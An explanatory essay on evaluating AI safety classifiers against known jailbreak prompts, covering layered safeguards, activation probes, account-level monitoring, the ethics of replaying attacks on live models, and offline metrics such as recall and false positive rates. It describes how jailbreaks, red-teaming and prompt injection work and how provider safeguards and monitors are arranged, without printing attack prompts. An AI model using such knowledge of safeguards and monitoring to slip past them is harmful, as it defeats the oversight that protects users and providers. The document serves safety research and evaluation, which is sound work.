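# Running known adversarial prompts against live AI models, and testing safety classifiers without doing so

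## The question, and where attack content meets a model

Companies train AI chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. An adversarial prompt is an input written to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent, and one that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Researchers collect and publish such prompts and use them to test safety classifiers, which are programs that score a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as harmful or harmless. Such a test may need only stored examples, or it may also involve sending the attacks to a live model, meaning a hosted model that answers queries under its provider's terms.

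Suppose a researcher has downloaded 2,000 published jailbreak prompts and built a new classifier. Each is a known adversarial prompt, meaning that somebody has already published or recorded it, so running it again reveals no new method. If her classifier scores prompts alone, she can count how many it flags without sending any to a commercial model. If it scores answers, a model on her own machine can write them. Only a claim about a commercial product, such as that it still gives harmful answers to these prompts, requires someone to query that product. In practice, avoiding live models is harder than this suggests, because some ordinary research tools send the prompts to one without the researcher intending it.

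### The parts of a guarded system

A prompt to a commercial model passes through several components before an answer comes back. In the design that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes for Anthropic's Claude models, an input classifier scores the prompt and can block it. A prompt that gets through goes to the model, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. An output classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time against the same model with them, so the behaviour of a model without classifiers is a poor guide to how the product behaves.

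A classifier can trigger steering as well as blocking. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, the company's system can add text to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to steer the model towards a harmless reply. An outside observer may not be able to tell a steered reply from any other.

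Developers also monitor at the account level, across many conversations. Anthropic summarises some kinds of interaction and analyses the summaries for patterns that no single exchange would show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable widely released model, describes escalating responses to accounts that cross its risk thresholds in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity: closer review, additional monitoring, a more restrictive configuration, suspension or a ban. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model itself refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk.

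That last practice affects measurement as well as discipline. If the researcher runs all 2,000 prompts from one account, the provider may reclassify the account partway through, and the later prompts would then go to a stricter system. Her total would mix results from two configurations, and she might not be able to tell from the replies when the change happened.

A provider can test its model separately from the safeguards around it. OpenAI runs a fixed set of known jailbreaks against the model with the production safeguards switched off, and warns that this "only measures one layer" of its defences. It also reruns older jailbreaks against the model and safeguards together. An outside researcher with an ordinary account can test only the complete system, and often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier.

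### What each kind of classifier needs

To test an input classifier, the researcher needs only prompts. She can run it on her 2,000 attacks, and on several thousand harmless prompts to see how often it flags those by mistake, without running any other model.

Testing an output classifier requires answers from a model, but these can be stored ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several of Anthropic's classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges, in which human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A published list of jailbreaks, however, may contain only prompts, in which case the researcher has to run them on a model to get answers. If that model refuses, its answers are harmless and the classifier has nothing to catch. On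 the high-risk biology prompts in OpenAI's fixed set, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and its successor GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had aimed those prompts at earlier models, so the gap is weak evidence about everyday traffic, but it does show that a current commercial model can be a poor source of harmful answers. An older or less guarded model on the researcher's own machine may supply more of them.

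Newer systems often score the prompt and the answer together, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own and are recognisable only beside the question. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe first scores the prompt alone, then rescores the conversation as each batch of the answer arrives. In Anthropic's tests with human attackers, this classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but used 50% more compute. To test a classifier of this kind, the researcher has to keep each answer attached to its prompt in her dataset.

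The remaining kind does not work from text at all. While a model processes text it produces activations, long lists of numbers at each of its internal layers, and a small classifier called a probe can score those directly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, traces the technique to diagnostic work of 2016 that asked what information one could read off a model's internal states. The simplest probe is a weighted sum. With ψ for the activations at one token, W for a list of learned weights and b for a learned constant, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

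p = σ(Wᵀψ + b),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This costs almost nothing, because the model has computed ψ anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, against roughly 8 billion for a separate small classifier. In their final system a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more expensive classifier.

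To test a probe, the researcher must run the guarded model on each prompt, but the model does not have to answer. Its activations are available once it has processed the prompt, and Anthropic reports that they can signal harm before the model has formed a response. To score a stored answer too, she can run the prompt and answer through the model together, without generating any new text.

A probe fits only one model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Commercial services generally return text but not activations, so an outsider who works on probes needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters she can download and run locally. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) attaches probes to an unmodified copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, and scores them on two stored datasets, ToxicChat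 and WildGuardMix. The attack content does reach a model in such a study, but no provider answers the queries.

### A research pipeline and its points of contact

A typical project has six steps: collect the prompts, label them, score them with the classifier, query a model, judge its answers and publish. Collecting the prompts means downloading files, which doesn't require a model.

Labelling produces a labelled dataset, which is a stored set of examples with their correct verdicts. Many published sets already include labels. If the researcher distrusts them, the quick remedy is to have a hosted model relabel every row, which sends all 2,000 attacks to a live model. If the model labels each prompt three times and she takes the majority vote, she makes 6,000 such calls before running her own classifier.

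Scoring the classifier against the labels is called offline evaluation. It gives recall, the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless examples that it wrongly flags. If the classifier runs on her own machine, the examples stay there. But some classifiers are hosted services, and researchers like to include them for comparison. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* includes separate guard models and online services as baselines in its comparison tables, and each of these takes an extra model call. A service built to score harmful text is a more natural place to send it than a chatbot, but a provider still receives the text.

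Querying is the most obvious point of contact, though it counts as one only if the model is live. Judging, which is easier to miss, means deciding whether an answer was harmful. A person or a model can do this, but with thousands of answers to read, researchers tend to choose a model. Anthropic grades its safety evaluations with its own models and has people check the results. Cunningham and colleagues used language models to write a list of criteria for each dangerous question, then used further model calls to check how many of the criteria an answer met. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

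Anthropic can do this on its own systems. An outsider who copies the method with a hosted judge sends the provider the attack and, worse, the harmful answer it obtained. Requesting the grading criteria is also a problem, because asking what a good answer to a dangerous question would contain is close to asking the question. So even a study that runs every attack on a local model can send its most sensitive material to a live one for judging. The researcher wants only a grade, but she cannot know in advance whether the provider's classifiers will distinguish that from a request for help with a weapon.

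A hosted coding assistant creates the same exposure with even less warning. It sends the contents of the files it opens to a live model, which then writes or repairs code. If the researcher's script crashes on row 412 and she asks the assistant why, it opens the data file and sends that row and the rows around it to the provider. Error messages and logs that print a sample of the data have the same effect. The attack text may also affect the assistant itself, as in the related and known problem of prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document redirect the model that reads it.

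Providers enforce their rules inside these tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had begun blocking people working on software exploits and vulnerability analysis, with an error message citing the usage policy. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. The report relies on users' complaints, but it shows that blocks can interrupt professional coding sessions. Those users were developing exploits, which differs from debugging a script that loads jailbreaks. Whether a file of old attack prompts would trigger a block probably depends on the prompts and on when the session takes place.

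Publishing sends nothing to a model unless the researcher asks a hosted assistant to tidy an appendix full of examples. She can avoid both kinds of accidental contact with modest effort by using a local model as labeller and judge, and by giving the coding assistant a dummy file with the same columns and harmless text.

### Four set-ups

These distinctions leave four ways to run the study. A study is classified by its most exposed step, so a test on stored data is, for most purposes, a test with a live model if a hosted chatbot supplies the labels.

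| Set-up | What runs | Where the attack content goes | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone on stored data | The classifier | It stays on the researcher's machine | One classifier |
| Local open-weight model | A downloaded model, with or without a classifier | It stays on the researcher's machine | A stand-in for the commercial system |
| Live model with permission | The product, or a version that the provider sets up for testing | To a provider that expects it | All the layers, or those the provider opens to testers |
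| Live model without permission | The product, through an ordinary account | To a provider that does not expect it | All the layers at once, account monitoring included |

Running a classifier alone on stored data costs the least and is the easiest to repeat. How reliable its scores are depends on how closely the stored attacks resemble future ones. Anthropic's alignment researchers reported good results for probes on held-out examples, but advised testing against attackers who adapt before taking such results at face value. Adding a local open-weight model lets the researcher generate new answers and access the model's activations. It also allows an end-to-end test, which runs the classifier and model together and counts the harmful answers that get through, though the researcher is then testing a system she assembled herself.

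Permission affects both what a tester may do with a live model and what she can learn from it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a special testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Anthropic's attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against its production-grade classifier system, with support from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which outsiders report security flaws. Both are examples of authorised testing, which is adversarial testing that the provider has agreed to by contract, programme or written permission. Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme in 2026 specifically for potential cybersecurity jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model, so a researcher with 2,000 old prompts on assorted subjects would have to check whether the programme covers replaying them.

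A researcher without the provider's permission sends the same prompts through an ordinary account, sees only the model's text replies, and risks having the provider treat her experiment as an attack. Some researchers want providers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

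## Ethical arguments for and against sending known attacks to a live model

Computer security researchers have long had to decide when they may experiment on systems they don't own, and their field has written guidance on it. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the principles of medical research ethics to computing. USENIX, which runs one of the main academic security conferences, publishes ethics guidelines for submitted papers. Neither document addresses whether the researcher may send her 2,000 old jailbreaks to a commercial model, but people on both sides draw many of their premises from the two.

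### What the research-ethics texts ask for

*The Menlo Report* has four principles. The first three come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to medical and behavioural research. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, which usually requires their informed consent. Beneficence means maximising probable benefits and minimising probable harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, was added by Dittrich and Kenneally and covers legal diligence, openness about methods and accountability for the results.

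Dittrich and Kenneally also widened the range of studies that need ethical analysis. They ask whether a study could harm people, including those it reaches only through a computer system, whereas review boards traditionally ask whether it has human subjects. So a researcher who queries only a chatbot still has to consider the provider, its other customers, criminals who might read her results, and society at large.

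The USENIX guidelines for 2026 are more specific. They cover experiments on live services, including interfaces "that give access to otherwise non-public algorithms or models", a description that fits a commercial chatbot. Researchers should first analyse the possible harms to the provider, such as computing costs, lost staff time or damage to the state of the system, and to its ordinary users. They should reduce even small risks by running smaller experiments or using other methods, including more difficult ones. In the paper, they should justify the method and list the remaining risks. USENIX adds that similar experiments in the past do not by themselves justify new ones.

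USENIX has relaxed its requirements for research that breaks a provider's terms of service. In 2025 it wanted papers to discuss the justification. The 2026 guidelines require authors to have weighed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate, but let them leave out some or all of the details. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, no longer requires an ethics appendix, though it strongly encourages one and still refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. It expects established research approaches to need only limited ethical analysis, but calls for fuller analysis wherever the risk of harm is substantial. Even a routine replay of old jailbreaks may need the fuller analysis, because some of the prompts concern weapons.

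### Arguments against

When two methods would answer the same question, researchers should use the one that puts other people at less risk, a rule that USENIX's advice on alternative methods supports. Scoring a classifier on stored prompts is less risky than sending the prompts to a company's servers, so researchers should not use the live model when either method would answer their question. Often the two methods do not answer the same question, for example when a researcher wants to know whether a product still answers the prompts. The ethics texts also do not require researchers to eliminate all risk, and Dittrich and Kenneally warn that trying to do so can have "a chilling effect on beneficial research".

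Stored data is less of a safeguard if a hosted model judges the answers. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested a new way of judging whether a jailbreak had worked. They state that all their experiments used existing public datasets and that they generated no new harmful content, which is the kind of restraint this argument recommends. But their default judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and they chose their models mainly for their low refusal rates. Judging one stored answer took about eight model calls and five web searches. At that rate, 2,000 answers would need some 16,000 model calls. The paper's statement about new harmful content can be true all the same, but it doesn't mean that the harmful text stayed away from live models. (The paper also describes two of its datasets as coming from non-public sources,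 which is hard to square with the statement that all of them were public.)

A second objection is that researchers should not run the prompts without the provider's consent, because they should not experiment on a system against its owner's wishes. Providers forbid unauthorised jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, bars users from instructing a model to produce harmful outputs "without prior authorization from Anthropic".

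Informed consent in the medical sense supports this argument less than it seems to, because it protects a person's right to decide what happens to her, and Dittrich and Kenneally note that organisations may warrant different consideration from individuals. In a well-known 2021 case, researchers sent flawed code changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether they would catch the flaws. The study used the developers' time and trust without their agreement, and leading security conferences responded by creating ethics committees. A company that receives 2,000 extra queries is not harmed in the same way, although employees who review the flagged conversations do lose some time.

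The provider's wishes matter more because the researcher accepted its terms when she opened her account. Dittrich and Kenneally expect researchers to identify the contracts and acceptable-use policies that apply to their work and to design studies that respect them. They allow exceptions where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, provided that the researcher has an ethical justification and accepts the consequences. USENIX allows similar exceptions to terms of service. Lack of permission is therefore a strong but not conclusive reason not to go ahead.

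A researcher can often remove the objection about consent by asking for permission or choosing a different model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports testing only models whose licence allowed adversarial evaluation or for which the researchers had institutional authorisation. Anyone relying on permission should check what it covers. Dittrich and Kenneally hold that consent to one research use does not extend to another. By the same reasoning, approval to look for cybersecurity flaws would not cover replaying weapons prompts.

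The third objection is that a successful jailbreak makes a model write text that could help somebody do harm, so nobody should replay jailbreaks without a good reason. This is a sound argument for care, but it applies to local models as much as to live ones. A downloaded model with weak safeguards may well write more harmful answers than a commercial product that refuses nearly everything. Only a study that generates no new answers avoids the objection entirely.

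The harm from sending known attacks to a live model depends partly on whether its answers would work. Wu and colleagues took answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks, split them into steps, looked up each step on the web and checked the order. Their method rejected 51% of the sampled answers from one benchmark, 35% and 22% from two others, and none from the fourth. The samples were small, between 49 and 77 answers, and nobody independently confirmed that the rejected answers were wrong. Still, the result suggests that a fair share of supposedly dangerous answers would not work. This is little reassurance for subjects such as biological weapons, where Wu and colleagues say a model should refuse to engage at all, whether or not its answer would be correct.

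The researcher also controls what happens to an answer after the model has written it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) studied when models comply with requests, and its harmful material included 601 prompts. The researchers used the providers' official interfaces with the safety layers active, did not search for new attacks, and left the raw answers to the harmful prompts out of their planned data release. An answer in a restricted file is much less dangerous than one in a public appendix, though the provider may also hold a copy.

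The fourth objection is that replaying a known prompt produces little benefit to set against the risks. Jailbreak research is valuable when it exposes weaknesses that nobody knew about, and a known prompt exposes one that somebody has already recorded. Dittrich and Kenneally make it harder to answer this objection by pointing to publications and careers, because they count only benefits to society.

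The best-known version of this complaint is *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (Rando, 2025), an essay by the AI security researcher Javier Rando. He brought the argument to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, the same year. Rando compares jailbreak research to the competition for ever smaller gains on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. He contrasts it with research on buffer overflows, memory errors that attackers use to take control of programs. He argues that after the original paper on that attack, the important work consisted of new kinds of exploit and new defences, and researchers did not write hundreds of papers on minor variants. He advises against working on new jailbreaks without a very good reason.

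Colleagues replied that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. They also pointed out that researchers are poor judges of the importance of their own papers. Rando largely agreed, but thought people should work on more promising problems where they could.

Rando objects less to replaying old attacks than his essay's title suggests. He objects to papers that announce a slightly better attack. He regards jailbreaks themselves as a tool for evaluating safeguards, and notes that researchers still measure robustness with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than its marginally improved successors. Old attacks are useful for measurement because researchers can run the same one on many systems and compare the results. Researchers learn almost nothing new about how models fail in general from a replay, but they can learn that a particular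 product currently fails, which its developer and users may not know. The objection therefore counts against a project that would show only that an old attack works on one more model, but it has much less force when somebody would act on the result.

### Arguments in favour

People use finished products, which combine a model with several safeguards. The public has an interest in knowing how those products behave, and neither a dataset nor a home-made substitute reproduces the whole combination, so somebody has to test the products themselves. The premises are hard to dispute, given how much Anthropic's classifiers changed the results of its own jailbreak tests. Rando also thinks that recent gains in robustness owe much to closed systems with many components, and that these systems are harder to evaluate because they are closed.

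But the argument leaves open who should do the testing. The developer can test its own product more cheaply and with more information than anyone else, since it can switch off one layer at a time. Showing that outsiders should also test it requires a further argument about trust.

One argument for letting outsiders also test a developer's product is that people should not have to rely on the developer to judge itself. A developer gains when its product looks safe, and this interest can influence which tests it runs and which results it publishes. Auditors and food inspectors exist for similar reasons. Accepting this argument does not require accusing any developer of dishonesty.

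It is unclear how independent testers must be. An outside organisation with a contract is more independent than an employee, but the developer still chose it and may have limited its work. If every test needs the developer's approval, the developer can turn away its most persistent critics. Dittrich and Kenneally raise a similar problem with studies that involve many service providers, where requiring unanimous agreement could make beneficial research impossible. But they also call it undesirable to proceed with risky research without involving the affected parties, or at least making them aware of it. The argument from trust is therefore a good one for independent testing and for proposals such as a safe harbour for researchers, but a weaker one for testing by a researcher who never asked for permission.

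The best argument for replaying an old prompt is that it tests whether a developer's announced repair stops the attack it was meant to stop. A repair may fail, or a later update may undo it, and outsiders cannot tell without trying the attack again on the current product. People who depend on the repair therefore have reason to want someone to try.

Providers change hosted models over time. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, eight of the nine model names did not refer to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the study will test whatever the providers are running at the time. Old weaknesses can also persist. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports successful jailbreaks of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI using general approaches already described in the literature. The exact wording of the prompts was not public, so they were not quite known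 prompts, and this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

The same paper shows how a replay can lose its value. Its author told no provider before publication, reasoning that the approaches were widely known and revealed no new technical flaw. But a provider may know about an approach without knowing that its current model is still vulnerable to it. If retesting is justified because somebody can then fix the problem, the researcher ought to report what she finds. USENIX expects researchers to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them, unless they have strong reasons to wait.

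The remaining argument is that a ban on running published jailbreaks stops mainly careful researchers, because people who want to misuse a model will run them whatever the usage policy says. The ban therefore prevents little misuse while depriving the public of the researchers' findings, so it should exempt these researchers. Dittrich and Kenneally offer some support for this view of risk. In their example, a researcher who runs malicious software on his own machines might accidentally infect other computers, and they would weigh that risk against the infections and crashes that users already experience. By the same reasoning, 2,000 more attack prompts add little to the attacks that a large provider already receives.

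This argument shows that one researcher's extra traffic does little harm, but she still has to show that her study does some good. It also leaves out that the rules, besides deterring people, let a provider suspend the account of someone who keeps asking about weapons, without first having to prove what that person intended. If a provider exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, misusers would make the same claim. The argument is a good reason for providers to create a way to verify researchers, but a poor excuse for a researcher who ignores one that is available to her.

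### Possible harm to the model

Some people also worry that adversarial testing might wrong the model itself. If an AI system has interests that hostile treatment damages, researchers have a reason to avoid such treatment when it serves no purpose. Few people would reject this inference, but people disagree about whether any present system has interests.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* that the two models could end chats in its consumer products in "rare, extreme cases" of persistent harm or abuse by users. It described the feature mainly as part of its exploratory work on AI welfare. Anthropic said it remained highly uncertain about its models' moral status and was looking for precautions that would take few resources, in case the models' welfare mattered. Its usage policy now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive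 or cruel behavior toward our models".

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that AI safety and AI welfare are in apparent tension, because safety measures such as constraint, deception and surveillance would raise serious ethical questions if applied to beings whose interests matter. Sceptics answer that a language model has no experiences and that its expressions of distress imitate human writing. On that view, a hostile prompt does not harm the model, and concern for the model distracts from harm to people. There is no agreed test for experience in a machine. Anthropic's feature is a precaution under this uncertainty, not evidence that its models suffer.

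A single test prompt falls well outside these concerns because it isn't sustained, and it isn't needless if it answers a real question. Most known jailbreaks also contain no cruelty towards the model. A request for weapon instructions, for example, is dangerous because of what a person might do with the answer. Sending 2,000 such prompts in separate conversations is repetitive but still has a purpose. A study would come closer to the clause if it subjected a model to long sessions of insults and threats to settle a question that earlier work had already answered. If the worry is justified, it also applies to local models, so running such a study on the researcher's own machine would not help.

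The separate ban on jailbreaking does not require sustained conduct, so one unauthorised prompt could breach it while falling well short of breaching the clause on cruelty.

### A test of justification

The arguments that survive can be turned into four questions for the researcher to answer before she sends anything:

1. Is her question about a classifier or about the whole deployed system?
2. Would stored data or a local model answer it well enough?
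3. Has the provider agreed to the test?
4. Can she keep the harmful answers from spreading?

A researcher should establish that she needs the live model before asking the provider for permission to test it. She does not need it if her question is only about a classifier or if a substitute would answer it, and having permission does not change that. If she does need it, and has both permission and a secure way to handle the model's answers, she can run the smallest test that would settle her question.

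The decision is difficult when a test is necessary but the provider refuses permission or never replies. The researcher then needs everything USENIX asks for: an analysis of the risks, a reason for breaking the provider's terms and a plan to limit the damage. She also needs a finding that matters to other people. Even then, some answers are too dangerous to justify an unauthorised test. USENIX tells researchers and reviewers to accept that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research.

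Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two input classifiers catches more of her 2,000 adversarial prompts without flagging more harmless ones. She can test both on the stored set, which produces no harmful answers to contain. Sending the prompts to a commercial chatbot would add risk without improving the comparison, so she should not do it even if the provider would allow it.

She might also ask which classifier would prevent more harmful answers in practice. That depends on the model behind it, because catching prompts that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harmful answers. She can get a rough answer with a local model. She would need a live model only to make a claim about a named product, and an outsider usually cannot install her own classifier in it.

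**Checking that a reported flaw was fixed.** Suppose a researcher reported a jailbreak to a provider, which now says it has fixed the flaw. She can check this only on the deployed system, because the fix might be in the model, a classifier or the account monitoring, and she has none of these on her own machine. She is already in contact with the provider, so she can ask permission to retest in one message.

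The test can also be small. Models vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so a single refusal proves little. If the attack still works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attack still works one time in ten, she has a 95% chance of seeing it succeed within 29 attempts. If it works one time in a hundred, she would need 299 attempts for the same chance. She can stop at the first success and set a low limit on the answer's length, so that she learns the model complied without collecting the full instructions. A run of refusals would show that this prompt no longer works often, but a reworded version might still get through. The test is easy to justify if the provider agrees to it. Even without that agreement, a handful of attempts on a moderately harmful subject is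 easier to defend than most unauthorised tests, because the need is clear and the burden on the provider is tiny.

Measuring how often a product gives dangerous help requires testing the deployed system, but a useful estimate can mean eliciting many harmful answers. Suppose the true rate on a researcher's prompts is 4%. By the usual formula for a sample proportion, she needs about 369 prompts to estimate it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 1,475 to estimate it to within one. She should expect about 15 harmful answers from the smaller study and 59 from the larger one. Following USENIX's advice to scale down experiments would make her estimate less precise, so she has to decide how much precision the finding needs.

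Even a precise figure would describe her collection of old jailbreaks, not the product's everyday use. It would also depend on the judge. Wu and colleagues built a set of 154 answers in which models had deliberately given false help instead of refusing. The existing judging methods they tried counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks, while their own method counted 42%. A researcher who uses a lenient judge could therefore report many answers as dangerous when they would not have helped anyone.

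Permission matters most for this project because it involves the most prompts, the most harmful answers and the greatest chance of drawing the provider's staff into an investigation. The provider also has the most to fear from the result, and so the most reason to refuse. If it refuses, the researcher could take the project to an organisation that already has testing access, or publish the refusal. If she had tried both and the public had a strong interest in the answer, a small unauthorised study of less dangerous subjects might be defensible. Replaying hundreds of weapons prompts through an ordinary account would not be, because a somewhat more precise percentage would not justify creating a file of weapon instructions without permission.

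## Testing a classifier on labelled examples

The researcher with 2,000 old jailbreaks can answer many questions about her classifier without asking a provider's permission, because a classifier only takes in text and returns a score. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines content moderation as a function f_p(x), which equals 1 if the content x is harmful under a policy p and 0 otherwise. A classifier estimates this function by computing a score s(x), usually between 0 and 1, and flagging x if the score reaches a threshold t. If people have already labelled each text in a fixed set as harmful or not, she can count how often the classifier's decisions differ from their labels.

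Offline evaluation would be a good method even if live testing carried no risk. A researcher can give several classifiers exactly the same texts and include as many harmless ones as she likes. The results are also stable. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran 25 combinations of model and benchmark with three random seeds each, and the standard deviation of the error rates never exceeded 0.012. Hu released every classification decision, so other researchers can reanalyse the results without running a model.

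Error rates measured this way describe the set of examples, so most of the work goes into building it well.

### Building the set

Anyone testing a classifier on labelled examples first has to write a policy that states what counts as harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier. The policy had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also listed permitted content that resembles the forbidden kind, such as sex education and hate speech quoted for commentary. Imprecise instructions make annotators fall back on their own judgement and label inconsistently, so OpenAI held regular sessions on difficult cases and clarified the instructions afterwards.

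A policy for jailbreaks also has to specify whether the classifier should detect attacks or harmful requests. If somebody uses an elaborate jailbreak to ask for a cake recipe, a classifier that detects attacks should flag the prompt, but one that detects harmful requests should not. The researcher has to decide which she is testing before anyone labels the examples.

She also needs harmless examples, because attacks alone cannot reveal a classifier that flags everything. Hu tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, as a moderator. It caught 92% of the harmful items but also flagged 85% of the harmless ones, so it would have scored well on a test containing only attacks. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guards that handle several media, similarly warns that a high safety score can come from indiscriminate flagging. The harmless examples should include both ordinary messages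 and borderline ones, such as questions about the history of chemical weapons or innocent requests phrased like jailbreaks. She should report results for the two groups separately, since a classifier that rarely flags ordinary messages may still flag many borderline ones.

Several people should then label each example independently, with a majority vote to settle disagreements. A common measure of their agreement is Fleiss' kappa,

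κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A low kappa may mean careless work or a vague policy, but it may also mean that reasonable people disagree. Markov and colleagues note that a majority vote can then erase the views of a minority, including the people whom hateful text targets.

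Labels also need checking after the vote. Checking a random sample finds few errors in rare categories, because nearly all of the sample is harmless and everybody agrees about it. OpenAI's auditors instead took, for each category, ten examples that annotators had labelled as violations and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. The company also split its training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. People reviewed a sample of the examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the disputed examples.

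The researcher now divides the set into a development part, for choosing the threshold, and a test part, for reporting results. All prompts from one website, author or template should go in the same part. For example, OpenAI's red-teamers found that a classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. With a random split, similar tweets would appear in both parts, and relying on the hash sign would raise the test score. A test on text from a different source is more likely to expose this problem.

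The researcher chooses the threshold on the development part of the labelled examples, freezes it, and reports error rates on the test part. For some classifiers, she has to choose more than one number. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for model answers, the unmodified base guard flags an answer if any score along it reaches 0.91 or three in a row reach 0.86. If she tried many such rules on the test examples and kept the best, she would report a better result than she could expect on new text.

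### Error rates and the threshold

Each test example ends up in one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a harmful example that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless example that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it lets through. From the counts, the researcher calculates

recall = TP / (TP + FN),

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN),

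precision = TP / (TP + FP).

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one kind of text. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both kinds and on how many of each the set contains. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Many papers report only the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide to which errors a classifier makes. On Hu's seven benchmarks, two small general-purpose models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, had similar accuracies of 83% and 80%. Gemma missed 7.5% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones, while Qwen missed 26% and wrongly flagged 15%. Gemma would therefore suit an operator whose priority is catching dangerous requests, and Qwen would suit one more concerned with not annoying customers.

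Part of such a difference may come from the threshold alone. Raising t makes a classifier flag fewer examples, so recall and the false positive rate both fall or stay the same. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Plotting precision against recall gives another curve, and the area under it summarises performance across all thresholds. Markov and colleagues reported that area for each category of their policy. On their public test data, it ranged from 0.61 for extremely graphic violence to 0.97 for sexual content.

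To compare two classifiers fairly, a tester can set each threshold so that both have the same false positive rate, then compare recall. *ExpGuard* (2026), on a guard for finance, health care and law, reports 86.2% recall on prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. Comparing classifiers this way can change which design looks best. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small classifier on the same data as a larger guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The small classifier matched the larger guard's overall accuracy and had far higher recall at a strict false positive rate. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, so the result does not rule out a benefit on harder attacks.

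### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

Suppose a service receives one million messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier catches 95 attacks and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Precision is therefore 95 / 10,094, just under 1%, and a reviewer who reads every flagged message will read more than 100 harmless ones for each attack.

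With π for the share of messages that are attacks, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Reducing f to 0.1% cuts false alarms to about 1,000 and raises precision to about 9%. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 harmless messages.

On a test set where half the examples are attacks, the same classifier, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, has a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 97%. On the million messages, its F1 score is under 2%. Its recall and false positive rate are the same in both cases, so the researcher should report those and apply them to any mix of traffic that interests her. Accuracy doesn't help here, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the million messages.

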